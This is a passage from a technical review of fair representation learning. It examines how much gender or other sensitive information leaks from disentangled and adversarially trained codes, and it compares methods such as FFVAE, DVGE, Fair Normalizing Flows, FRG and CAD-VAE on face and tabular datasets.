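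These figures are close to those in the coin example, and parity reduces accuracy nearly as much. A classifier with no parity gap between men and women can be at most about 73% accurate, however well its encoder disentangles. Always predicting "no heavy makeup" is 61% accurate.

Creager and colleagues compared FFVAE only with β-VAE on these images, and neither was better in every case. For men without glasses, FFVAE was more accurate at every level of the parity gap. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, none of the FFVAE settings produced a small gap. Creager and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that "none of the models performed robustly across all possible subgroups" in the real data.

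The fairest results seem to have depended partly on noise. Each time the classifier saw an image during training, the researchers gave it a new code sampled at random from that image's distribution. When they gave it the encoder's means instead, accuracy rose but the parity gap became much worse. The noise in z had presumably been hiding information about gender that the means still contained. Anyone who has the encoder can obtain those means, so the promise of fairness for any later classifier would hold only if everyone used the noisy codes.

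Choosing a fair model is also harder than it may appear from the published curves, which show only the best trade-offs from a sweep of settings. A developer needs a test set with sensitive attributes to find out which setting gives a small gap on a new task.

### How much gender remains after deletion

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Debiasing via Gradient-based Explanation on Representation*, directly measured the leakage of gender information. They trained a FactorVAE and an ordinary VAE to compress each CelebA face into ten numbers, deleted the dimensions that encoded gender, and trained a new classifier to recover gender from the rest. The classifier was a neural network with five hidden layers, so it could use complicated combinations of the remaining dimensions.

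Deleting the sensitive dimensions lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.8% to 73.6% with FactorVAE and from 80.4% to 74.6% with the ordinary VAE. By the counts in *SwordBench*, always guessing "woman" would be right for 58% of all CelebA images and 61% of those in the standard test set. Deletion therefore removed only about 29 to 34% of FactorVAE's advantage over always guessing "woman", and 26 to 30% of the ordinary VAE's.

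The disentangling encoder made almost no difference. Deletion lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points with one encoder and by 5.8 with the other. On a test set of about 20,000 images, sampling error alone is around 0.3 points for each accuracy figure, and retraining the encoders with new random seeds could change the results by more.

FactorVAE's small benefit is unsurprising, because the method uses no gender labels and its penalty favours mixed codes when factors are correlated. CelebA also has 40 labelled attributes, besides unlabelled ones such as lighting, and a ten-dimensional code cannot give each of them its own dimension. Zhang and colleagues' figures show how poorly deletion works on codes learned without labels. They did not include FFVAE in this test, which might leak less because it was designed to concentrate gender in one dimension.

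Much of the remaining leakage could also come from correlations in the data. Park and He found a correlation of −0.789 between "Wearing Lipstick" and "Male". Guessing "woman" for everyone with the lipstick label and "man" for everyone else would be right about 88% of the time. That label alone therefore predicts gender better than either encoder's full ten-dimensional code did. A code that recorded CelebA's other attributes perfectly would leak more about gender after deletion than the codes in this experiment.

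A leakage of 73.6% therefore doesn't show how badly FactorVAE mixed the factors. In their dSprites audit, Creager and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the code with the true values of the other factors. An equivalent comparison on CelebA would use the other 39 labels, though these don't cover everything in a photograph.

### Lost information and surviving proxies

Zhang and colleagues identified two problems with deleting sensitive dimensions from the codes of real-world data. The classifier becomes less accurate if a deleted dimension also holds information about the target, and it can still be unfair if the remaining dimensions hold information about gender, perhaps through beards or hair length.

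They attributed both harms to incomplete disentanglement. That explains the lost information about the target, at least when the deleted dimension would have held only gender in an aligned code. But proxies for gender survive even in a perfectly aligned code, and some are very strong. According to *SwordBench*, at least 99.9% of the CelebA faces with a goatee or a moustache are labelled "Male". Better alignment makes such proxies easier to find, but a developer still has to decide whether to delete them too.

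Removing a concept can also damage other information in much larger encoders. *SwordBench* tested 16 methods for finding a direction that corresponds to a concept in the features of modern image models, such as CLIP and DINOv2. A developer can strengthen or suppress the concept by moving the features along that direction. How well a direction detected its concept did not reliably predict how much moving along it would disturb other concepts. A direction that predicts gender accurately may therefore be a poor choice for removing gender.

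### Perturbing every dimension instead

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, DVGE (Debiasing via Gradient-based Explanation), deletes nothing. It begins with a trained encoder and a classifier d that predicts the sensitive attribute from the code. For each image, DVGE computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each dimension would affect the classifier's loss, a measure of its error. Dimensions that matter more to the prediction have larger gradients. DVGE computes a similar gradient for the target classifier, g, while g is being trained. It then changes the code z to

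z′ = z + Clip( η₁ ∇d(z) − η₂ ∇g(z) ),

where ∇d(z) and ∇g(z) are the gradients of the two losses. The η₁ part moves the code in the direction that makes the sensitive attribute harder to predict, and the η₂ part moves it in the direction that makes the target easier to predict. Clip limits the size of the change. In the CelebA experiments, no dimension could move by more than 10% of its value.

Suppose the gender classifier computes the score 2z₁ + z₂ and predicts "woman" when the score is positive. Deleting z₁ would leave z₂, which also helps to predict gender. DVGE changes both, moving z₁ twice as far because its weight is twice as large. With η₁ = 1, η₂ = 0 and a standard loss, the code (1, 1) becomes about (0.91, 0.95), and the score falls from 3 to 2.76. The change is larger when the classifier is less certain, up to the limit.

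The target classifier trains on the perturbed codes, so it should learn to rely less on whatever reveals gender, including proxies. Switching to another sensitive attribute requires a new sensitive classifier and a new target classifier, but not a new encoder.

The table shows how accurately classifiers could predict gender from the edited codes, with η₂ set to zero. "Original" means the classifier trained before any editing, and "retrained" means a new one trained on the edited codes.

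| Encoder | Gender classifier | Unedited code | Dimensions deleted | DVGE, η₁ = 0.2 | DVGE, η₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | Original | 79.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 45.8% |
| FactorVAE | Retrained | 79.8% | 73.6% | 73.5% | 64.8% |
| Ordinary VAE | Original | 80.4% | 72.2% | 71.9% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary VAE | Retrained | 80.4% | 74.6% | 73.3% | 66.8% |

At η₁ = 0.2, DVGE left about as much leakage as deletion did. At η₁ = 1, it left much less, and a retrained classifier using FactorVAE codes was only 4 to 7 points better than always guessing "woman".

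Testing with the original classifier makes DVGE look far more effective than it is. That classifier's accuracy is 45.8%, worse than guessing, because DVGE moves each code in the direction that makes that particular classifier wrong. Some information about gender remains, and a retrained classifier uses it to reach 64.8% accuracy. A developer who tested only with the classifier used for the editing would miss this leakage.

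A more serious limit on the leakage figures is that DVGE perturbs codes only while training the target classifier. After training, the classifier receives the unedited code, from which gender can still be predicted 79.8% of the time. DVGE can therefore make one classifier fairer, but it does not produce a code that is safe to share. This loses the main attraction of deletion, which was supposed to guarantee parity for any classifier trained later.

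### Accuracy and fairness on faces and credit records

Zhang and colleagues compared DVGE with FFVAE, FD-VAE and adversarial training. FD-VAE adds a third part to the code to hold information that the target and sensitive attribute share. Adversarial training trains an encoder so that a second network cannot predict the sensitive attribute from the encoder's output. The researchers made each comparison across a range of settings, using both the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap.

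| Data | Sensitive attribute | Target | Parity gap of a perfect classifier | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | Oval face | 0.094 | All methods kept their accuracy as the gaps shrank; DVGE was slightly more accurate than FFVAE and FD-VAE |
| CelebA | Gender | Attractive | 0.398 | DVGE had clearly better trade-offs |
| CelebA | Gender and youth | Attractive | 0.445 | DVGE was better overall, but its lead shrank as the gaps approached zero |
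| South German Credit | Age | Credit risk | 0.188 | DVGE was better on parity; FFVAE and adversarial training reached smaller equal opportunity gaps, but with lower accuracy |
| South German Credit | Age and foreign-worker status | Credit risk | – | DVGE was much better on parity and about equal on equal opportunity |

DVGE performed about as well with the ordinary VAE as with FactorVAE, although FactorVAE was generally somewhat better. Disentanglement therefore helped a little, but the method did not depend on it.

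The comparison may have put FFVAE at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues only tried values of α and γ between 1.0 and 6.4. In their own dSprites experiments, Creager and colleagues used values of γ from 10 to 100, and MIG improved steadily with γ only when α was at least 300. The best values can differ between datasets, but low values weaken the predictiveness and independence terms, which would make FFVAE behave more like an ordinary VAE.

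The "Attractive" label also limits what we can conclude from the face results, because it records annotators' opinions, and their standards seem to differ by gender. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports that 67.9% of women and 27.9% of men in its CelebA training set have the label. Park and He grouped CelebA's attributes into bundles that tend to occur together. Among women, the estimated share labelled attractive was 75% for a bundle associated with youth and makeup and 6% for one associated with ageing and facial hair. Among men, the shares were 28% and 10%. The equal opportunity gap compares only people who have the label, so a classifier can close the gap and still reproduce these standards.

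The credit data have different weaknesses. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) page, they cover 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, and borrowers repaid 700 of them as agreed. A classifier that approves everyone is therefore right 70% of the time. It also has an equal opportunity gap of zero, because it approves all the good borrowers in every group. FFVAE and adversarial training had smaller equal opportunity gaps but lower accuracy, so the smaller gaps may partly reflect similarly indiscriminate predictions.

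They could also be due to chance. A test set containing a fifth of the records would include about 140 good borrowers. If these were split equally between two age groups and 85% were approved, the measured difference between the groups would typically vary by about 6 percentage points from one random test set to another.

The parity results have another problem, because the dataset's creators deliberately included far more bad loans than the bank had. This changes each group's overall approval rate and therefore the parity gap. It doesn't systematically change a given classifier's equal opportunity gap, which depends only on the good borrowers. DVGE had its clearer advantage on parity, the measure that would transfer less directly to the bank's real customers. The data can't be used to check for gender discrimination, because the only column that mentions sex gives the same code to single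 men and to women who are not single.

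## Recovering sensitive attributes from fair representations of tabular data

In the CelebA experiments, one probe recovered gender from codes where another had failed. This problem also matters for tables of income, loan and court records. Under one plan for using fair representations of such data, a trusted party with access to the sensitive attribute would compute the codes, check them and pass them to companies, which could then train any classifier they liked. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) tested how safe such codes would be. They ran an automated search for the strongest probe against each of eight methods from the previous decade. Most of these methods do not attempt disentanglement, but their goal, like that of deleting part of a disentangled code, is to leave no trace of the sensitive attribute.

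### Why a deterministic encoder keeps the information

A deterministic encoder always gives the same code for the same record. In a standard neural network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies an activation function to every resulting number. Some activation functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, are one-to-one, meaning that different inputs give different outputs. If the matrix multiplications also keep different records distinct, each code corresponds to exactly one record.

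Cerrato and colleagues proved that such an encoder removes no sensitive information at any layer:

I(code; sensitive attribute) = I(record; sensitive attribute).

In the proof, the code is a new name for the record. Renaming the records doesn't change their entropy or their joint entropy with the attribute. The mutual information between record and attribute therefore stays the same, because it equals the sum of their entropies minus their joint entropy.

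For example, suppose a table has two columns: income band, from 1 to 10, and gender, which is 1 for women and 0 for men. All combinations are equally common. An encoder computes

code = income band + 0.001 × gender,

so women in band 3 get 3.001 and men in band 3 get 3. The two groups almost coincide, and a probe that applies a single cut-off to the code is right at most 55% of the time. But a finer probe that checks the third decimal place is always right. Reducing the weight from 0.001 to 0.000001 makes gender harder to find, but the code still contains the full 1 bit of information about it. Only a weight of exactly zero removes it.

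That exception shows a gap in the theorem, which as printed requires only the activation function to be one-to-one. A weight matrix can also merge records, for instance by ignoring a column. However, almost every matrix keeps a finite set of records distinct, and training rarely produces one that doesn't. The theorem is therefore better read as describing what normally happens than as proving a strict impossibility. It also doesn't show how easily a probe can find the information. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that probes may become less accurate as the groups' codes move closer together.

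### How noise, rounding and separate encoders can remove it

If the encoder adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each code, the best possible probe for gender is right only 50.2% of the time, while the income bands, which are 1 apart, remain easy to distinguish. The theorem does not apply because the same record can now produce many codes, and different records can produce the same one. As with FFVAE on CelebA, the protection works only if users receive the noisy codes and not the encoder's means.

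An encoder can also hide sex by rounding each code to the nearest whole number. Women and men in band 3 then both get 3, and no probe can tell them apart. Quantised codes, which can take only a limited set of values, use the same principle. Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds a little, so in 32-bit arithmetic the sigmoid function gives exactly 1 for any input above about 17.

The popular ReLU activation function turns every negative number into zero, so it can also merge records, but it is hard to train a network to merge the right ones. With discrete data, the information in the code stays constant until two records receive exactly the same code, and then it changes abruptly. Neural networks learn by following slopes, and here the slope is zero almost everywhere.

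*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) avoids the problem by training a separate one-to-one encoder for each group. Records from different groups can then share a code, although two different records from the same group cannot. In the paper's example, each record consists of two numbers. Records in the first group cluster around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and those in the second around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The target is positive when both numbers have the same sign. Reversing both signs for the second group places its clusters exactly on top of the first group's, so no probe can distinguish the groups. The target remains easy to predict, because it is now positive almost exactly when the first number is positive. However, encoding a record requires the person's sensitive attribute, even after training.

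### The ten-year benchmark

Cerrato and colleagues used six datasets:

| Dataset | Target | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | Ethnicity |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| Bank marketing | Taking out a term deposit | Age |
| German credit | Credit risk | Gender |
| US census data, Alaska | Income above $50,000 | Race |
| US census data, Hawaii | Income above $50,000 | Race |

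The experiments use Alaska and Hawaii because automated model search predicted race there much better than logistic regression did, which suggested that race would be hard to remove. The German credit results deserve less weight because the dataset is an older version of South German Credit and has the same ambiguous column for sex.

For each method and dataset, the researchers split the data at random 15 times, using two-thirds for training. On each split, they tried 100 combinations of settings with three-fold cross-validation and kept the combination that best predicted the target. They then retrained the model with 11 values of γ, from 0 to 1, in the objective

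(1 − γ) × classification loss + γ × fairness loss.

These steps account for nearly all of the study's roughly 225,000 model fits and produced 7,920 trained encoders. To find the strongest probe for each encoder, the researchers gave the code from the network's second-to-last layer to an AutoML program, which automatically tries different types of classifier, settings and ways of preparing the data. This took another 110,000 fits, or about 14 per encoder.

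The table shows how well the resulting probes predicted the sensitive attribute when γ was high.

| Method | How it tries to remove the attribute | Noise or rounding | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Penalises mutual information with the attribute, using on-off neurons that fire at random | Both | Near chance |
| DetBinaryMI | Same penalty, without the randomness | Rounding | Near chance |
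| VFAE | VAE that penalises differences between the groups' codes | Noise | Near chance |
| ICVAE | VAE that penalises an estimate of mutual information | Noise | Near chance |
| DebiasClassifier | Adversarial training | Neither | Often well above chance |
| NVP | Gathers the attribute in one dimension and sets it to zero | Neither | Often well above chance |
| DeepDomainConfusion | Penalises differences between the groups' codes | Neither | Often well above chance |
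| LFR | Maps people to a set of typical examples | Neither | Often well above chance |

The results fit the theorem, although the methods differ in more than noise and rounding. The closest comparison, between BinaryMI and DetBinaryMI, suggests that rounding is enough without noise. A version of DebiasClassifier with ReLU also leaked, at a fairly constant level regardless of γ, so the theoretical ability to merge records did not help much.

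Two details of the study may have put some methods at a disadvantage. The researchers chose each model's settings with the fairness loss switched off, so the settings may not have been the best for removing information. Also, LFR as originally described appears to use random, discrete codes, but the benchmark's implementation produced deterministic, continuous ones.

### Fair decisions from a leaky code

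Cerrato and colleagues distinguish between fair allocation, which concerns the decisions of one classifier, and an invariant representation, which contains no information about the sensitive attribute. The eight methods performed about equally well overall on fair allocation, and raising γ made decisions fairer. DebiasClassifier had the best trade-off between accuracy and parity on COMPAS. Its decisions were mostly fair at high values of γ, but AutoML could still recover ethnicity from DebiasClassifier's representation.

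In the income example, a lender that accepts everyone with a code above 5.5 accepts half the women and half the men, so the parity gap is zero. But the third decimal place still reveals each applicant's gender, so another lender could use the same codes to reject every woman.

A small gap can also result from poor predictions, as in the coin-flip example. Cerrato and colleagues suggest this is why methods that leave the attribute in the code can still appear fair.

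They conclude that invariance is the main reason to use these methods. For a single classifier, a developer has simpler options, such as adjusting the final predictions, which is provably optimal if the sensitive attribute is available at decision time.

### Strong and weak probes

Adversarial training is especially likely to give a false impression of safety, because the encoder learns to defeat only one kind of probe. Balunović and colleagues demonstrated this on the Adult dataset by attacking three adversarially trained encoders. Against LAFTR, they used a probe with three hidden layers of 200 neurons instead of one hidden layer of 8. For the other two, preprocessing the codes before training the probe was enough to recover the sensitive attribute.

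| Method | Accuracy on income | Gender probe of the kind used in training | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.4% | – | 59.6% |

MaxEnt-ARL appeared perfect in the first test but was the worst in the second. Fair Normalizing Flows, the method with separate encoders, also provides an upper limit on the accuracy of any probe, here 61.1%. Because its encoders are one-to-one, it is possible to calculate exactly how likely each code is in each group, and the best probe chooses the group in which the code is more likely. However, the calculation starts from an estimate of how records are distributed in each group, so the limit is only as reliable as that estimate.

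*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) offers a narrower guarantee that covers only logistic regression. One of its methods gives every dimension of the representation the same average in each group, so logistic regression can't tell the groups apart. But suppose a dimension is 0 for every man, −1 for half the women and 1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, yet a probe that ignores the sign can still identify every woman.

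When Sinigaglia and colleagues tested their two methods on Adult, deep neural networks recovered gender from the codes only about 57% of the time, even though the encoders were deterministic. This is a useful counterweight to the theorem, since information can remain in a code and still be hard to extract. A stronger probe might still recover gender more often, and they did not use AutoML to look for one.

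Some recent work still relies on weak probes. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe's AUC for the sensitive attribute fell from 0.746 to 0.542. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. But a linear probe would also have missed most of the gender information in the income example. Shkabrii and colleagues used both linear and non-linear probes on FairSplit, and the non-linear probe recovered the sensitive attribute in every setting, including Adult and COMPAS.

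*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) is a better example to follow, although it deals with text rather than tabular data. Its main probe was the strongest found in a search. Three other types of probe predicted gender from edited codes of short biographies, and they were right only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more often than always guessing the larger group.

### What a cleaner code costs

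Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test on tabular data in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* They trained 1,800 models on five datasets, using Fair Normalizing Flows to remove the sensitive attribute, then tried to recover it from the codes with logistic regression, boosted trees and three neural networks. The table compares ordinary models with the codes that leaked least. For these results, they first deleted half the positive examples from the group with fewer of them, which widened the difference between the groups. The equalized odds gap extends the equal opportunity gap to people whose true label is negative.

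| Dataset | Best probe's AUC | Parity gap | AUC on target | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.93 → 0.58 | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.40 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.90 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.79 → 0.55 | 0.43 → 0.05 | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.20 → 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.63 → 0.52 | 0.07 → 0.01 | 0.75 → 0.68 | 0.08 → 0.14 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 → 0.56 | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.71 → 0.64 | 0.15 → 0.11 |

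Even the best codes revealed a little about the sensitive attribute, but they nearly closed the parity gap. As a tradeoff, predictions became less accurate on all five datasets, and the equalized odds gap widened on four. If a larger share of one group has a positive label, a useful classifier can give both groups the same rate of positive predictions only if its error rates differ between them.

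### Limiting the harm instead

A developer might argue that a code can contain some sensitive information as long as nobody can do much harm with it. This standard is reasonable because leakage and the parity gap are closely related. Every probe is also a classifier that someone could use to make decisions. If its average accuracy across the two groups is b, its parity gap is 2b − 1, and the best possible probe has the largest gap of any classifier that uses the code. The 61.1% accuracy limit for Fair Normalizing Flows therefore means that no classifier trained on the code can have a parity gap above about 0.22, provided the estimated distributions are correct.

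This kind of limit protects groups better than individuals. If a code reveals gender with certainty for 5% of people and not at all for the rest, no classifier using the code can have a parity gap above 0.05, even though those 5% have no protection.

Most earlier limits also came from the training data, so they might not hold on new data. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) introduced FRG, a method that lets the developer choose a maximum parity gap, ε, and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ. With ε = 0.08 and δ = 0.1, for example, the method should produce a code that allows a gap above 0.08 at most 10% of the time.

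FRG first sets aside 10% of the training data. It uses the rest to train a VAE that preserves as much information as possible while keeping a cautious estimate of the worst parity gap below ε. It then trains a separate adversary to predict the sensitive attribute from the codes, measures the adversary's parity gap on the held-out data, and calculates a confidence interval with Student's t-test. If the whole interval lies within ε of zero, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It does not test a second encoder on the same data, because repeated attempts would make an encoder more likely to pass by chance.

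The guarantee assumes that the people in the data are independent draws from the population where others will use the code, that the sample is large enough for the t-test, and that the adversary achieves the largest possible parity gap. The last assumption is subject to the same problem as weak probes. Held-out data can expose an encoder that only looked fair on its training data, but not a leak that the adversary missed.

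An adversary can miss a leak because the groups differ in size. About 67% of the people in the Adult dataset are men. Suppose a code divides people into two types, one 75% male and the other 60% male. The most accurate adversary predicts "man" for everyone and has a parity gap of zero, but a classifier that accepts only the first type has a gap of about 0.17. Luo and colleagues define the ideal adversary by its parity gap, which avoids this problem, but they approximated it by using standard methods to train a classifier to predict the attribute. They also tried a guarantee based on mutual information, which needs no adversary, but found it too loose to be useful.

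The first assumption can fail when the population changes. Parikh and colleagues trained codes on data in which both groups had the same rate of positive labels, then tested them on data in which the rates differed. The parity gap rose from 0.02 to as much as 0.19. They did not test FRG, but its guarantee also does not cover a change in these rates that alters the records within each group.

Luo and colleagues tested FRG on Adult, health records and Californian census data, training it 20 times for each setting with δ = 0.1. FRG stayed within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs and found a solution in at least 90%. Of six competing methods, those that met the limits as reliably were generally less accurate. The results are encouraging, but with only 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% even if none failed. The tests also relied on trained classifiers to find the worst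 gap, so they don't show what a stronger adversary could do.

Very strict limits can make the code useless for prediction. With ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01 on Adult, FRG found no solution when its safety margin was small. With a larger margin, it found codes that predicted income with an AUC of 0.59. With an even larger margin, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

### Disentanglement in tables

Direct evidence on disentangled codes for tables is limited. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) suggests that VAE methods that work for images may be ineffective for tables. Images contain a lot of repetition, so a strong penalty can compress them without losing much. The columns of a table usually repeat less, and the same penalty may discard useful information. The paper's method therefore sets a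 target for how much information the code should carry, and adds FactorVAE's penalty on dependence between dimensions.

Census records lack the factor labels required to compute the usual disentanglement scores, and a decoded table row is harder to judge by eye than a decoded face. Lang and colleagues vary one latent dimension at a time and measure how much each reconstructed column changes. They summarise these changes in an index of how well the dimensions are separated. On data with known factors, the index agreed well with existing scores.

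However, columns do not correspond one-to-one with factors. In the Adult dataset, one column records sex and another records family relationship, with values that include "husband" and "wife". If one dimension controls both columns, deleting it to remove sex also removes information about marriage. If each column has its own dimension, the code is better separated, but after the dimension for sex is deleted, sex can still be recovered from "husband" and "wife" in the other.

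Other methods designed for tables include *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) and *A Systematic Framework for Tabular Data Disentanglement* (2026). The latter proposes passing the output of one model through another to make the parts of the code less dependent on each other, which is different from aligning each part with an underlying factor.

In the ten-year benchmark, NVP came closest to finding and deleting a sensitive dimension. It uses a reversible network to gather the sensitive attribute in one dimension, sets that dimension to zero, and passes the result through a second reversible network. Its codes still leaked the attribute on all six datasets.

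## Adding a third code for information that target and sensitive attribute share

Fairness methods work less well as the target and the sensitive attribute become more correlated. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) showed this with about 3,000 models in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*. They used the Adult census data and CI-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In CI-MNIST, the target was whether a digit was even, and the sensitive attribute was whether its background was blue or red. The researchers first trained models on images where half of the even digits and half of the odd ones had a blue background. They then changed the shares to 10% of even digits and 90% of odd ones, and finally to 1% and 99%. In the test images, colour and target were always independent, so a perfect classifier would have had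 no gap between the two colours.

Every kind of model, including ordinary networks, adversarial methods and FFVAE, became less accurate and less fair when trained on correlated data. On CI-MNIST, the stronger correlation reduced both more. The comparison was generous to the methods because Reddy and colleagues reported each method's best result on each measure, even when those results came from different settings.

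In many cases, probes trained on the frozen codes recovered more information about the sensitive attribute from the codes of fairness methods than from those of ordinary networks. On Adult, the part of FFVAE's code that was meant to exclude the sensitive attribute leaked more information about it than the undivided codes of the adversarial methods did.

A representation split into a target code and a sensitive code has no good place for information that concerns both attributes, so several methods add a third, shared code to hold it.

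### FD-VAE

The Fairness-aware Disentangling VAE (FD-VAE) first appeared in *README* (2020). *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version with a target code, a sensitive code and a shared code, each with 20 dimensions. During training, one classifier predicts the target from the target code, and another predicts the sensitive attribute from the sensitive code. Two adversaries learn to predict the sensitive attribute from the target code and the target from the sensitive code, while the encoder learns to prevent this. This pushes information relevant to both attributes out of the target and sensitive codes. The decoder still needs that information to rebuild the image, so it should end up in the shared code.

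To make predictions, Park and colleagues freeze the encoder and discard the sensitive code. They pass the shared code through one more layer, trained to help predict the target while preventing an adversary from recovering the sensitive attribute. They then add the result to the target code.

The table shows what each step contributed on CelebA, with "Attractive" as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute. The parity gaps are estimates based on the published error rates for each group and the shares of women and men labelled attractive in the training set.

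| Training | What the classifier receives | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Approximate parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFVAE | Non-sensitive code | 62.2% | 15.0 points | 24 points |
| Two codes with adversaries | Target code | 64.1% | 3.4 points | 14 points |
| Three codes | Target code | 60.3% | 1.8 points | 9 points |
| Three codes | Target and shared codes | 67.1% | 19.8 points | 32 points |
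| Three codes | Target code and re-encoded shared code | 64.1% | 1.3 points | 16 points |

Most of the improvement over FFVAE came from the adversaries. A version with the adversaries but two codes instead of three had the same accuracy as the full method, and its equal opportunity gap was only 2.1 points larger. Each gap has a sampling error of about 1 point, so the benefit of the third code could be due to chance.

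All of these accuracies are also low. Guessing "attractive" for every woman and "not attractive" for every man would be right about 70% of the time. FD-VAE's gaps were small on UTKFace, another set of face photographs, but it predicted whether people were under 35 with only 54.1% accuracy on a balanced test set, where random guessing would get 50%.

Probes on CelebA also showed that the shared code had absorbed much of the information meant for the target and sensitive codes. It predicted attractiveness with 67.2% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for the target code. It also predicted gender slightly better than the sensitive code did, at 68.9% against 67.3%. FD-VAE's training objective has no term that specifically prevents this.

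### Conditional mutual information as a training goal

Alignment and independence conflict when the target and sensitive attribute are correlated. To address this, *FADES* (Jang and Wang, 2024) uses a target code z_Y, a sensitive code z_S, a shared code z_R, and a background code for everything else. It predicts the target from z_Y and z_R, and the sensitive attribute from z_S and z_R.

Training then reduces the conditional mutual information between the two predictions, ŷ for the target and ŝ for the sensitive attribute:

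I(ŷ; ŝ, given z_R) = H(ŷ, given z_R) − H(ŷ, given ŝ and z_R).

Conditional mutual information measures how much the predictions of the target and the sensitive attribute still reveal about each other once the shared code is known. It can be zero even when both predictions are perfect and the attributes are correlated, as long as the shared code accounts for the correlation. Ordinary mutual information can't be zero in that case.

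FADES estimates this conditional mutual information by swapping codes between images. Suppose the target is smiling and the sensitive attribute is gender. The method combines one person's shared code with each target code in the batch and averages the resulting smile predictions. It then repeats the calculation using only target codes from people of the same gender. If the average changes, the target codes contain information about gender that the shared code does not account for. FADES computes its estimate from the entropies of these averages, using the true gender labels in place of ŝ. It makes the same comparison with the attributes reversed.

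A shared code that contained all the information would also reduce this quantity to zero. Jang and Wang therefore add a term that makes predictions from the shared code alone as uncertain as possible. On UTKFace, the best weight for this term was around 0.5. Larger weights made the predictions less fair, perhaps because they pushed the correlated information back into the target and sensitive codes.

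### How CAD-VAE changes the calculation

In *CAD-VAE* (2025; AAAI 2026), Ma, Zhao and colleagues keep the same four codes but estimate leakage differently. They argue that FADES is unstable because its estimate depends on which people are in each batch.

CAD-VAE trains two additional classifiers, called opponents. One tries to predict gender from the target code alone, and the other tries to predict smiling from the sensitive code alone. The opponents learn while the encoder is frozen. The encoder then learns, with the opponents frozen, to make their predictions as uncertain as possible. It does this by minimising the leakage loss:

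−[ H(ŝ, given z_Y) + H(ŷ, given z_S) ].

The derivation starts from I(ŷ; ŝ, given z_R) and replaces ŝ with the whole sensitive code, which gives

H(ŷ, given z_R) − H(ŷ, given z_S and z_R).

Ma and colleagues treat the first term as constant and remove z_R from the second, which can only increase the entropy. The loss is therefore based on a lower bound, which can be small even when the conditional mutual information is large. For example, suppose the target code is a random coin flip and the shared code records whether that flip matches the person's gender. The target code alone reveals nothing about gender, so its part of the loss is as low as possible, but given the shared code, it reveals gender completely.

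The simplification still suits CAD-VAE's final classifier, which receives only the target code. For every such classifier to satisfy demographic parity, the target code must be independent of gender, whatever the shared code contains. Low conditional mutual information alone would not ensure this independence, because the target code could duplicate gender information from the shared code.

However, the leakage loss is only as reliable as the opponents. A stronger probe recovered much of the sensitive information from the codes of MaxEnt-ARL, which trains its encoder in a similar way. Ma and colleagues support their claim that CAD-VAE's target code is free of the sensitive attribute with a two-dimensional map of codes for coloured digits. The colours look evenly mixed in the map, but a strong probe would be a better test.

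A further term, the relevance term, controls what goes into the shared code. Training maximises

[ H(ŷ, given z_R) − H(ŷ, given y and z_R) ] + [ H(ŝ, given z_R) − H(ŝ, given s and z_R) ],

where y and s are the true labels. CAD-VAE estimates these entropies by swapping codes, as in FADES. If a smiling person's shared code is combined with target codes from the whole batch, the average prediction should be uncertain. If it is combined only with target codes from other smiling people, the prediction should be confident. The shared code then can't determine the smile by itself, and the target code has to contribute. CAD-VAE also penalises total correlation between the target, sensitive and shared codes. None of these terms restricts the background code, which takes up 416 of the 512 dimensions.

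### Where the bits go in the coin-flip example

In the coin-flip example, smile and gender contain 1 bit each and share 0.278 bits. Ma and colleagues describe the shared code as the intersection of the two attributes, which suggests putting 0.278 bits in the shared code and the remaining 0.722 bits of each attribute in its own code.

No code can divide the information this way. The 0.278 bits are not a separate piece of either coin, but a measure of how often the two coins agree. To make smile and gender independent of each other once it is known, a shared code has to hold at least 0.71 bits about them. There are several ways to build one:

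| Shared code | Target code | Sensitive code | Accuracy from the target code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | Empty | Whether gender and smile agree | 50% |
| A hidden coin that smile and gender each match 88.7% of the time | Whether the smile differs from the hidden coin | Whether gender differs from the hidden coin | 50% |
| Gender | How broadly the person smiles, ranked within their gender | Empty | 70% |

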